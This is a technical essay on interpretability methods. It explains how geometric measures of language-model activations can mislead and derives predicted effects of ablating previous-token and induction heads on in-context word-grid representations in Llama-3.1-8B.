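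*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses plots of this kind to judge whether the grid remains after suppression. The plots include dashed lines between grid neighbours, which help readers see a grid but may also lead them to see one in a fairly disordered cloud of points. Readers can recognise a drastic difference by eye, but they cannot measure the size of a partial one that way.

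As a baseline without structure, the same work plots 16 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, one per word, and the grid does not appear. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost equally far apart, with distances that typically differ by about 1%. Sixteen points vary along at most 15 directions, so the first two components of random vectors carry slightly more than 2/15 of the variance, or 13%. A plot should include the share of variance it captures, because even a convincing grid is a small part of the geometry if it holds only 15% of the variance.

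### Dirichlet energy and a false signature

Dirichlet energy replaces the visual judgement with a number. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues define the energy of the class means as

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 .$$

Low energy means that neighbours lie close together. The measure excludes distances between words that are not neighbours, so it reaches its minimum of zero when all the points coincide and no grid exists. Park and colleagues ruled out this collapse by checking that their plots showed distinct points and by repeating the analysis with standardised activations, which gave similar but noisier results.

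The same weakness can produce a false signature. Suppose a suppression only halves every vector, an extreme case of the shortening caused by removing a term from the residual stream. Every difference $\mu_i - \mu_j$ is then half as long and its squared length is a quarter as large, so the energy falls by 75%. A researcher who had predicted tighter neighbours would seem to have found them, although the vectors' relative arrangement is unchanged.

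Dividing by the total variance, $T = \sum_i \lVert \mu_i - \bar\mu \rVert^2$, solves this problem. For 16 random vectors whose coordinates have variance 1, the expected values are:

| | Energy $E$ | Total variance $T$ | $E/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 393,216 | 61,440 | 6.4 |
| All vectors halved | 98,304 | 15,360 | 6.4 |

The value 6.4 is also a baseline for real activations. For this grid and any 16 distinct points, $E/T$ averages exactly 6.4 over all ways of assigning the words to the points. The lowest possible value is about 1.17, which the points reach only if they vary as smoothly as the grid allows. A researcher can shuffle the words a thousand times and count how often the shuffled ratio is as low as the real one.

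The ratio can still be misleading. Suppose half of the variance follows the grid, with a ratio of 2, and the other half lies in separate directions and is unrelated to the grid, with a ratio of 6.4. The overall ratio is 4.2. Suppressing a head that wrote half of the unrelated variance lowers the overall ratio to about 3.5, so the points look more grid-like even though the part that follows the grid has not changed. Reporting $E$ and $T$ separately would show that both fell.

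Noise in the class means has a similar effect. If each word's activations vary around their true mean with variance $s^2$, and each class mean averages $n_i$ or $n_j$ independent occurrences, noise adds about $s^2(1/n_i + 1/n_j)$ to the expected squared distance between the two means. Removing a previous-token head should reduce this variance, because part of it comes from differences in the preceding words. That alone lowers the measured energy, most strongly when each mean averages only two or three occurrences.

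### Separability and alignment

When the points have labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, a researcher can ask how well a flat boundary divides them. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, define the separability of two classes along a direction $u$ as the fraction of points on the correct side:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{1}[u^\top x_i \ge 0] + \sum_{i \in B} \mathbf{1}[u^\top x_i < 0]\right).$$

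They prove that the model's accuracy cannot exceed the best value of $S$ over all directions. This bound is of little use in a large model, because some direction will almost always separate 200 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. In practice, they trained a logistic classifier on half of the points and used its accuracy on the other half as the score. This score stays near chance for random labels, but it depends on the classifier and the number of training points. With 100 test points and an accuracy of 80%, its standard error is four percentage points.

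Separability does not depend on whether the model makes any use of the boundary. To name a label, the model compares the final activation with a fixed readout vector for each token, so the classes also have to differ along the direction that the readout uses. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the readout vectors of the two labels, this direction is

$$\delta = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\lVert r_A - r_B \rVert}.$$

Alignment describes how well the separation between classes matches the readout, and Yang and colleagues measure it in several ways. Output alignment is the accuracy of applying the readout directly to a layer's activations, skipping the layers after it. It takes the whole vocabulary into account, so a layer can score zero because an unrelated token always gets the highest logit.

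Variance-based alignment is the share of the total variance that lies along $\delta$:

$$V = \frac{\delta^\top C\, \delta}{\mathrm{tr}\, C},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\, C$ is the sum of the variances in all directions. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions carries about 0.02% of the variance on average, so even a share of 1% is large. $V$ ignores the labels, and the variance along $\delta$ may have nothing to do with them. The main text by Yang and colleagues describes $V$ as a proportion, but the formula in their appendix leaves out the division by $\mathrm{tr}\, C$. Anyone who used that formula as printed would get a quarter of the original value after halving every vector.

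Mean-based alignment does use the labels. It divides the distance between the two class means along $\delta$ by the typical spread within a class:

$$M = \frac{\delta^\top(\mu_A - \mu_B)}{\sqrt{(n_A s_A^2 + n_B s_B^2)/(n_A + n_B)}} ,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of points in each class and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are their variances along $\delta$. It can rise because the means move apart or because the classes become tighter, and these are different geometric changes. Yang and colleagues also report the product of $V$ and $M$, which makes the cause of a change still harder to identify.

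Kirsanov and colleagues show why separability and alignment need separate measures. They gave a model five worked examples of a sentiment task and varied which examples it saw. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but manifold capacity, a measure of how many classes a flat boundary can separate per dimension, hardly changed at the final layer. Since the classes remained about equally separable, the team attributes the failures mainly to poor alignment with the readout.

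### Effective and intrinsic dimension

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of points uses:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

If ten directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, $D$ is 10. $D$ does not depend on which directions these are, so replacing them with ten entirely different directions would leave it unchanged. One large eigenvalue can also dominate $D$. In GPT-Neo-125M, where a single dimension holds 43% of the variance, $D$ cannot exceed $1/0.43^2 \approx 5.4$, however many directions share the rest. A suppression that affected only that dimension could increase $D$ severalfold.

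A small number of points biases the ratio downwards. For large samples of $P$ points, with every coordinate recorded, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give a rule that reduces to

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{D_{\text{true}}} .$$

With 200 positions and a true dimension of 100, the measured value would be about 67. With 16 class means, the measured value can never exceed 15, so a fall in the true dimension from 1,000 to 100 would barely lower it. Chun and colleagues traced this bias to terms in which the same point appears more than once, and they correct most of it by averaging only over distinct points. At minimum, the suppressed and intact models need to be measured with the same number of points.

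Intrinsic dimension answers a different question, which is how many coordinates one needs to move around within the set locally. A curved line through 50 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but may have a much larger participation ratio. The TwoNN method estimates it from each point's distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. If the points have roughly even density locally, an estimate is

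$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})} .$$

Chun and colleagues say this method is often highly sensitive to noise. It uses only the smallest distances, where a little noise makes a large relative difference. It is also a poor fit for class means, since 16 points that represent 16 different words have no meaningful local neighbourhood.

### Curvature of a token path

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply a path turns at each token. With steps $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, the curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

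$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\, \lVert v_k\rVert}\right).$$

They averaged this angle over the sequence and defined straightening as the average at the first layer minus the average at a later one. The measure does not depend on the length of the steps or the path's overall direction.

If the points on a path are independent random vectors of similar length in a high-dimensional space, the average curvature, or angle between successive steps, is about 120 degrees. Two unrelated random steps would meet at about 90 degrees, but successive steps share a point. The first step moves toward that point and the second moves away from it, which makes the angle larger. A path with an average curvature of 100 degrees is therefore straighter than chance, although it turns by more than a right angle per token on average.

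Hosseini and colleagues confirmed their results with Menger curvature, the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three successive points. But they first set every step to length 1, which makes the Menger curvature equal to $2\sin(c_k/2)$, where $c_k$ is the angle they had already measured. Its agreement with the first measure therefore adds almost no independent evidence. Their other checks, on the participation ratio and on how far the first component outweighs the second, use different information, but on paths of only seven tokens, which limits the participation ratio to 6.

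### Comparing two clouds directly

The measures so far describe one set of points at a time. A researcher can also use a single similarity score to compare the intact and suppressed activations for the same inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs within each set, often as one minus the correlation between their activations, and then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities. A high score means that inputs with similar activations before the suppression still have similar activations after it.

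Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the activations for the same $n$ inputs, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, write the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\;\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\; L = YY^\top ,$$

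where $H$ subtracts the average. The score runs from 0 to 1. It tells a researcher that something changed but gives no indication of what, so it can support a prediction about where the change occurs, for instance that it begins at a certain layer, but not one about its kind.

The standard form gives scores that are far too high when there are few points. For two unrelated random sets of $n$ points, each in $P$ dimensions, an approximation quoted by Murphy and colleagues simplifies to $P/(P+n+1)$. With 16 points in 4,096 dimensions, the score is 0.996, so unrelated sets look almost identical. With 200 points, it is still 0.95. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which lowers these scores but does not remove the problem.

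A debiased version of CKA leaves out each point's similarity to itself and gives a score near zero for unrelated data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses it for language models after finding that adding random noise or shuffling the inputs increased standard CKA. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular debiased estimator can still give values far too low when researchers have only a sample of both the inputs and the coordinates. This matters more for brain recordings than for language models, where researchers can record every coordinate.

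### Rescaling, rotation and shifts

The table shows what happens to each measure in this section if the suppression halves every vector, rotates the whole cloud about the origin, or adds the same vector to every point. Just after the suppressed head, zero ablation and mean ablation with one overall mean differ only by the same vector added to every point.

| Measure | All vectors halved | Cloud rotated | Same vector added |
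|---|---|---|---|
| Variance share of each component | Same | Same | Same |
| Dirichlet energy | Falls by 75% | Same | Same |
| Energy divided by total variance | Same | Same | Same |
| Held-out separability | Nearly the same | Same | Nearly the same |
| Output alignment | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Variance-based alignment, as a share | Same | Can change | Same |
| Mean-based alignment | Same | Can change | Same |
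| Participation ratio, intrinsic dimension | Same | Same | Same |
| Curvature | Same | Same | Same |
| RSA with correlations | Same | Can change | Can change |
| CKA with the original cloud | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 |

Shrinking the activations can slightly change measured separability because common logistic classifiers penalise large weights, and smaller vectors need larger weights to produce the same output. The alignment measures change under rotation because the readout direction stays fixed. They can therefore detect a failure that CKA would miss, in which the rotated activations are as separable as before but the model can no longer produce the correct labels.

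In practice, suppression rarely shortens all vectors equally, and unequal changes in length can affect every measure in the table. One can check for this by rescaling each intact activation vector to its length after suppression and recomputing the measure. Any change that rescaling reproduces can come from length alone.

### Single numbers and model performance

A summary number can have a clear definition and still say little about how well a model works. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models, varying their size, amount of training text and training settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the readout matrix, which they define from its singular values $\sigma_k$ as

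$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Both $R$ and the participation ratio equal $D$ when all the directions in use have the same variance. Otherwise the two measures can differ widely. For example, a centred cloud with singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 4.0 and a participation ratio of 1.5. Two papers that each report an "effective dimension" may therefore not be reporting comparable numbers.

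The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the rank ranged from about 40 to 80. Two training settings, batch size and weight decay, strongly affected the rank without a matching effect on performance. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a model of 14 million parameters whose rank fell very low without the late-training decline that earlier work had attributed to low rank in some small models. They found that activations in the final layer varied little across training settings and did not explain the differences in performance.

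This caution applies only partly to suppression experiments. Kulkarni and colleagues compared models with different training histories, while a suppression experiment compares the same model with and without suppression, so batch size and weight decay cannot explain the difference. But a change in effective dimension is still not evidence that the model has lost or gained an ability.

Evidence on curvature is mixed too. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that curvature and two other measures correlate strongly with performance on downstream tasks. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in the middle layers, more curved paths are associated with greater uncertainty about the next token. Hosseini and colleagues found that paths became straighter as a model learned a word grid from its context, and that this straightening closely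 followed the model's predictions. When the same model learned from question-and-answer examples to name capital cities, the path through the answer did not become straighter. In a riddle task, the path through the answer was more curved with eight examples in the prompt than with none.

The size of a geometric change can also mislead. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final activation of ten models along the 5% of directions that the readout amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they shifted the predicted probabilities several times as much, because the model's top candidate tokens differ along those directions. A distance-based measure such as CKA could therefore stay close to 1 while the model's answer changes, though Xu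 did not test this. Recording the predicted probabilities alongside the geometry would catch such cases.

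## From the circuit to a predicted change in geometry

Before suppressing layers, a researcher has to use the circuit to predict whether a geometric measure should rise or fall, and ideally by how much. This is fairly easy for random walks on a graph of words, because the token before each word is always one of its neighbours on the graph. The researcher can then derive the arrangement of the class means from the wiring of a previous-token head in a few lines of algebra.

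### From a copied token to an average of neighbours

A previous-token head that attends exactly one place back adds $W_O W_V x_{t-1}$ to position $t$. Suppose for now that the head copies the vector, with $W_O W_V$ only multiplying it by a weight $a$. The part $m_p$ of each position's vector that comes from the preceding word $p$ is then $a\,e_p$, where $e_p$ is the vector for $p$ before the head acts.

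On a long walk, every neighbour of $c$ comes before it equally often, even if some neighbours are better connected than others. A word with four neighbours occurs twice as often as a word with two, but the walk moves from it to any given neighbour a quarter of the time instead of half, so the two effects cancel. With $N(c)$ as the set of neighbours of $c$, the class mean is

$$\mu_c = e_c + \frac{a}{|N(c)|}\sum_{p \in N(c)} e_p .$$

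*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives this formula with $a = 1$ and calls the operation neighbour mixing. Applying it once to the 16 random vectors that showed no structure when plotted produces a clear four-by-four grid. Neighbouring words end up close together because each one's class mean now contains some of the other's vector.

### A ring of eight words

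The size of the effect is easiest to work out on a ring, where every word has two neighbours. The figures for this example are original calculations, not published measurements. Number the words from 0 to 7 and give each a random vector in thousands of dimensions, so that the vectors are about equally long and nearly at right angles. Mixing gives

$$\mu_j = e_j + \frac{a}{2}\left(e_{j-1} + e_{j+1}\right).$$

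Any arrangement on the ring is a sum of modes, which are wave patterns that rise and fall $k$ times on the way round. Mode 0 is the same for every word, mode 1 rises and falls once, and mode 4 alternates from each word to the next. In mode $k$, the average of a word's two neighbours is $\cos(2\pi k/8)$ times the word's own value. Mixing therefore multiplies each mode by a fixed factor, and the variance of mode $k$ becomes

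$$s_k \propto \left(1 + a\cos\frac{2\pi k}{8}\right)^2 , \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7,$$

where $k$ and $8-k$ are the cosine and sine versions of the same wave.

PCA first subtracts the average, which removes mode 0. At $a = 1$, the remaining variances are 2.91 (twice), 1 (twice), 0.09 (twice) and 0, which add up to 8. The first two components are the two versions of mode 1. They carry $5.83/8$, or 73%, of the variance, and plotting them places the eight words in order around a circle.

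| Mixing weight $a$ | Variance in first two components | Participation ratio | Dirichlet energy divided by total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 29% | 7.0 | 4.6 |

If previous-token heads are the only source of mixing, suppressing all of them should produce the values in the bottom row. Shortening all the vectors uniformly cannot produce this change. It would also lower the Dirichlet energy itself, whereas here the energy doubles when $a$ falls from 1 to 0.

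A plot is a much weaker test than these numbers. Mode 1 has the largest variance whenever $a$ is above zero, so a plot could still show a recognisable ring even at $a = 0.1$, where the first two components hold only 34% of the variance. A suppression that removed nine tenths of the mixing might therefore look as if it had failed.

The formula also predicts the effect of changing the text instead of the model. If the text consists of random pairs of neighbours, half of all tokens follow an arbitrary word. Over many occurrences, these arbitrary words add the same vector to every class mean, and centring removes it. This halves the effective mixing weight, so the share of a ring's variance in two components should drop from 73% to 54% with every head intact.

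### Estimating the mixing weight

The circuit hypothesis does not determine $a$, but a researcher can estimate it from one measure on the intact model and use it to predict another. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised Dirichlet energy of 0.828 ± 0.076 for Llama-3.1-8B after 1,400 tokens of walks on a ring of 16 words. Unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07 on the same scale. Neighbour mixing on such a ring gives 0.828 when $a \approx 0.26$. At that value, the first two components should hold about 21% of the variance in the intact model and 13% after suppression.

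That change is far smaller than the drop from 73% to 29%, and a test would need enough data to detect it. The estimate is rough because the words' ordinary meanings also affect the energy. The score was also slightly lower, at 0.785, in short contexts where the ring was only partly visible, which is the opposite of what a growing ring should produce.

Neighbour mixing also determines which plane in activation space contains the ring. This plane contains the vectors $\sum_j \cos(2\pi j/8)\,e_j$ and $\sum_j \sin(2\pi j/8)\,e_j$, so moving the same words to new places on the ring gives a different plane. jackransome found barely aligned planes after rearranging words on a grid, which is consistent with this explanation. But jackransome did not expect that result and adopted the explanation afterwards, so it does not count as a successful prediction.

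### What the head really copies

The assumption of faithful copying is false for any single head. As *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* acknowledges, $W_O W_V$ has a rank no higher than the head's own dimension, so it cannot reproduce every vector it reads. Let $a$ now be the typical length of what the head writes relative to what it reads, and $r$ the typical cosine of the angle between the two. For random word vectors on the ring, the variances become

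$$s_k \propto 1 + 2ar\cos\frac{2\pi k}{8} + a^2\cos^2\frac{2\pi k}{8} .$$

At $r = 1$, this reduces to the earlier formula. If the head writes to a subspace of its own, $r$ is zero and mode 4, which separates odd-numbered from even-numbered words, has the largest variance. The first two components then show no ring, even though the head has copied the previous token and an induction head can read the copy. At $a = 1$, the ring has the largest variance only if $r$ is above about 0.15.

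A head in Llama-3.1-8B works with 128 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. For random vectors, this limits $r$ to $\sqrt{128/4096} \approx 0.18$. At that value and $a = 1$, the first two components hold 36% of the variance, and suppressing the head would lower that share by only seven percentage points. In real models, $r$ may be higher because several heads can copy different parts of the vector. Also, a handful of words differ along only a few directions, and one head might read all of them.

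Multiplying the actual word vectors by $W_O W_V$ before the experiment is therefore better than assuming a value for $r$. The sign of $r$ matters as well as its size, because if $r$ is negative, the head weakens the ring, and suppressing it should make the ring clearer. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as an indication of copying, and the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, which on random vectors has the same sign as $r$.

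### Several mixing steps and the MLPs

A model with previous-token heads in two layers mixes twice, so the factor for each mode applies twice. Two steps with $a = 0.5$ give 74% in the first two components and a participation ratio of 3.4, almost exactly the same as one step with $a = 1$. These cases look alike in the intact geometry but differ under suppression, since removing the only mixing step leaves 29% in the first two components, while removing one of two leaves 54%.

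MLPs are harder to include because they are not linear. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) include them in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For each head, they measure how much one kind of token attends to another, averaged over a large body of text. Starting from the embeddings, they combine these averages with the model's weights and run the result through its MLPs layer by layer. This method has no fitted parameters, and it reproduces how each token's average representation changes across layers in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

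Neighbour mixing is a special case of this calculation with one head, one step and no MLP. For a random walk, the attention averages would have to come from the walk itself, because the words are neighbours only in that walk. Adler and colleagues also define averages for a single text. A researcher could leave out the suppressed head and run the calculation forward to predict class means that include the MLPs' effects.

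Early in training, replacing every head with its average left the loss of three Pythia models unchanged, but the losses of the original and averaged models diverged around the time induction appeared. The averages therefore miss some of what the heads do, and the method may be more reliable for the previous-token half of the circuit than for the induction half.

### Induction heads could make the same ring

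At word $c$, an induction head attends to the words that followed $c$ earlier, and on a random walk these successors are graph neighbours too. The position of a successor $s$ contains $e_s + a\,e_c$, the successor plus its tag. If the induction head copies this with weight $b$, the class mean in later layers is

$$\mu_c = (1 + ab)\,e_c + \frac{a+b}{|N(c)|}\sum_{s \in N(c)} e_s .$$

Apart from overall scale, this is a single mixing step with weight $(a+b)/(1+ab)$. With $a = b = 0.5$, the weight is 0.8 and the first two components of the eight-word ring hold 67% of the variance. Suppressing the induction head should lower that share to 54%. Suppressing the previous-token head instead should lower it to 29%, because the induction head cannot locate the successors without the tags.

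Other values lead to other predictions. If $a$ is already 1, the combined weight is 1 for any positive $b$, so suppressing induction heads would not change the ring. An induction head might also write the successor in the form that the readout uses, which may have little in common with the input vector $e_s$ and so add nothing to the ring. A head that attends like an induction head but lowers the logit of the attended token could weaken the ring, so suppressing it would make the ring clearer. The induction circuit is compatible with a ring that weakens, stays the same or becomes clearer when induction heads are suppressed. Only the layer at which the ring is measured and the head's copying matrix can narrow down the prediction.

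A theory of the same geometry gives this second source of mixing a central role. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, treat each layer's attention as a mixture of attention to the same word, to its graph neighbours, to all words and to the first token. With the residual stream included, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ as the shares for the same word and its neighbours, the average vector $z_c$ of a word on the ring changes to

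$$z'_c = (1+\rho_A)\,z_c + \frac{\rho_B}{2}\left(z_{c-1} + z_{c+1}\right) + \text{a vector shared by all words}.$$

This is neighbour mixing with $a = \rho_B/(1+\rho_A)$, repeated in every layer. Yang, Tanaka and Hu prove that, as texts get longer and networks deeper, smooth modes such as mode 1 come to dominate rough ones, provided the MLPs don't amplify the rough modes enough to undo the effect.

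Their proof assumes that attention to neighbours is spread over all of them, roughly in proportion to how often each has occurred. An induction head can spread its attention this way, but a previous-token head attends to only one neighbour at a time. They report that attention to the same word, its neighbours or the first token makes up more than 72% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B. This figure does not show which heads build the geometry, because it includes attention to the first token, which cannot create a ring, and does not separate the attention that previous-token heads pay to neighbours from the attention that induction heads pay to them.

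The timing somewhat supports the induction side. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* lists this delay as an unsolved problem for its explanation. Noisy class means probably don't cause the delay, because on the eight-word ring with $a = 1$, four independent occurrences of each word would already put about 68% of the variance in the first two components. Heads that gather neighbours from the whole text would improve more gradually, as the theory requires.

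Comparing activations at single positions could distinguish the two sources. A previous-token head adds information about the word that came just before, while an induction head adds roughly the same mixture of successors whenever $c$ occurs. Activations for the same word should therefore cluster by the preceding word. Suppressing previous-token heads should merge these clusters, while suppressing induction heads should leave them separate, even in layers where it weakens the ring.

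### Two graphs in the same text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues make the opposite prediction from the same circuit. They argue that if induction were a sufficient explanation, no coherent graph structure should appear in the residual stream. They also gave the model a text that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring over the same 16 words. The principal components showed both graphs, in orthogonal subspaces. They take this as evidence against a circuit that only copies local transitions, because they expect such a circuit to blend the two graphs into one representation.

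Neighbour mixing contradicts the first prediction directly, and a further calculation casts doubt on the second. Place 16 words on a ring, and define a second ring that joins each word to the words three places away on the first. If the text spends half its time on each, the average predecessor is a blend of both, and mode $k$ has variance

$$s_k \propto \left(1 + \frac{a}{2}\left[\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16} + \cos\frac{6\pi k}{16}\right]\right)^2 .$$

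At $a = 1$, the two largest components belong to mode 1, show the first ring, and account for 34% of the variance. The next two belong to mode 5, show the second ring, and account for 20%. The two planes are at right angles, even though the head only adds the previous token.

The result depends on where the words are placed. With eight words instead of 16, the same construction cancels both rings completely. Whether neighbour mixing reproduces the plots of Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore depends on their grid and ring, and one would have to run the formula on those graphs to find out. This calculation does not affect their separate evidence for a representation of the whole graph, which comes from experiments that alter the activations.

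### The order of the layers

An induction head reads only tags from earlier layers, so suppressing a previous-token head can change where induction heads attend only in later layers. In GPT-2 small, the main previous-token head is in layer 4 and the five strongest induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, so suppressing it can affect all five. Suppressing a previous-token head in layer 6 could affect only those in layer 7, and suppressing one in layer 9 could affect none of them.

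Being in an earlier layer is necessary but not enough, because the induction head also has to read from the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. For a previous-token head $h_1$ and an induction head $h_2$, Elhage and colleagues measure this from the weights as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,\quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V ,$$

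and subtract the value expected for random matrices. The score lets a researcher name the pairs that should matter before running any suppression.

Neighbour mixing doesn't depend on a later head using its output, so a previous-token head that comes after all the induction heads can still contribute to the ring by adding the preceding word to each position. Suppressing early previous-token heads should therefore weaken both the ring and the copying of earlier transitions. Suppressing late ones should weaken the ring from that layer on but leave the induction heads' attention unchanged. If late suppression impaired copying as much as early suppression did, the loss would have to come from something other than missing tags. Since other heads can often supply the same tag, each group should include all the previous-token heads in its layers.

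### How much each prediction risks

Some of these predictions cannot fail. Suppressing a layer can't change the geometry before it, so a change there would point to an error in the code. For the same reason, suppressing late previous-token heads can't change the attention of earlier induction heads. The layer-order prediction could still fail, because it also says that suppressing early previous-token heads will change the attention of the induction heads.

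A researcher who has recorded a head's output can also calculate the geometry immediately after the zeroed head without running the suppressed model. A measurement there can show whether the head writes what the hypothesis claims, but not how the rest of the network responds to its absence. A prediction about later layers, where self-repair can occur, is therefore a riskier test of the hypothesis.

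| Prediction for the ring | Risk | Most likely reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Class means before the suppressed layer stay the same | None | An error in the code |
| Class means after it change in some way | Very low | The head wrote almost nothing |
| Suppressing previous-token heads lowers the variance share of the first two components and raises the energy ratio from that layer on, while suppressing matched heads does not | High | Other heads supply the mixing, or later layers restore it |
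| The variance share falls from one stated value to another | Very high | Any of the above, or a wrong value for $a$ or $r$ |

The control in the third row tests whether the change comes from the circuit. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues pushed activations along the direction from ring to grid, they recovered 0.449 of the difference in the model's preference between the two graphs. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed from shuffled graph labels had almost no effect. A similar control for a suppression experiment would subtract a random vector of the same length as the head's output at each position. If this dissolved the ring equally well, the change would not depend on the content of the head's output.

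A match is also stronger evidence if the researcher made the prediction before seeing the result. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* introduces neighbour mixing to explain an ablation result it had already reported, so that result cannot also test the formula. A researcher could test it on a new graph by first writing down the expected variance share and the layer where the change should begin, and only then suppressing heads.

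## Test on random walks over a word grid

Neighbour mixing comes from a dispute about one experiment. Park and colleagues found that a language model's activations took on the shape of a word grid, and concluded that this reorganisation lets the model predict the next word. Arditi suppressed attention heads in the same model and argued, in the 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that the grid is a by-product of the induction circuit. Several other researchers have since investigated whether the model uses the grid.

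### The grid and the claim that it helps

A walk over the four-by-four grid used by Park and colleagues gives a text like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives only this list of words as input. Its score at each position, called the valid-step probability, is the total probability it gives to the grid neighbours of the current word. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.20.

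After 1,400 tokens, the class means in layer 26 of 32 form a recognisable grid when plotted on their first two principal components. Early layers still reflect what the words ordinarily mean. When the team arranged words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring in layer 26, matching their assigned positions. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results, as did a hexagonal network of words.

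The main evidence that the grid is useful to the model is that, as the text gets longer, the Dirichlet energy reaches its minimum shortly before valid-step probability starts to climb quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. But the earlier change need not cause the later one, and both could depend on the same heads.

They also considered the possibility that the model merely copies words that followed the current one earlier. They represented copying as a strategy that scores 1 if a word has already appeared in the text and 0 if it has not. With $n$ equally likely words, the expected score after $l$ tokens is

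$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l} .$$

The model's scores on a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring matched neither this curve nor a stricter one that requires two earlier appearances. The scores rose slowly at first and then faster, which the team took as a sign of a more interesting mechanism.

However, the formula describes perfect copying. For 16 words, it gives 0.998 after 100 tokens, whereas the model in Arditi's reproduction needed about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90. This gap may simply mean that the model copies imperfectly. Park and colleagues also found that the model generally scored below their copying curves on the hexagonal networks.

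They also found that the point where accuracy starts to rise faster comes later on larger grids, following a power law. They compare this to percolation, in which scattered links suddenly join into one connected network, though they call the analogy loose. Copying would also take longer on a larger grid, because each word recurs less often.

### Suppressing the two kinds of head

To test the copying explanation directly, Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by induction score and, separately, by previous-token score. Arditi then set the output of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads on each list to zero. As a control, Arditi zeroed four different sets of random heads from outside the top 32 of both lists. The scores are averages over 16 walks, one from each starting word.

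| Heads set to zero | Valid-step probability | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not plotted |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not plotted |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Broken up |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not plotted |

The scores are good evidence that the model relies on the induction circuit, since the 32 heads removed are only 3% of the total and removing that many at random hardly matters. Removing the top induction heads lowered the score, but it still rose as the text got longer, whereas it levelled off when the top previous-token heads were removed.

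The circuit plausibly explains this difference. Induction heads further down the list may still work, and in a longer text they have more occurrences to copy from. But no induction head can find the right position if the tags are missing, however long the text is.

The evidence about the geometry is weaker. There is no plot for the random heads, so the best available control is the set of induction heads. Removing them damaged task performance far more than removing random heads did, yet the grid remained, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain why the grid disappeared when the previous-token heads were removed. A better control would also remove heads from the same layers, because previous-token heads may be in earlier layers than induction heads. Arditi also used only zero ablation, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from removing the heads' constant output.

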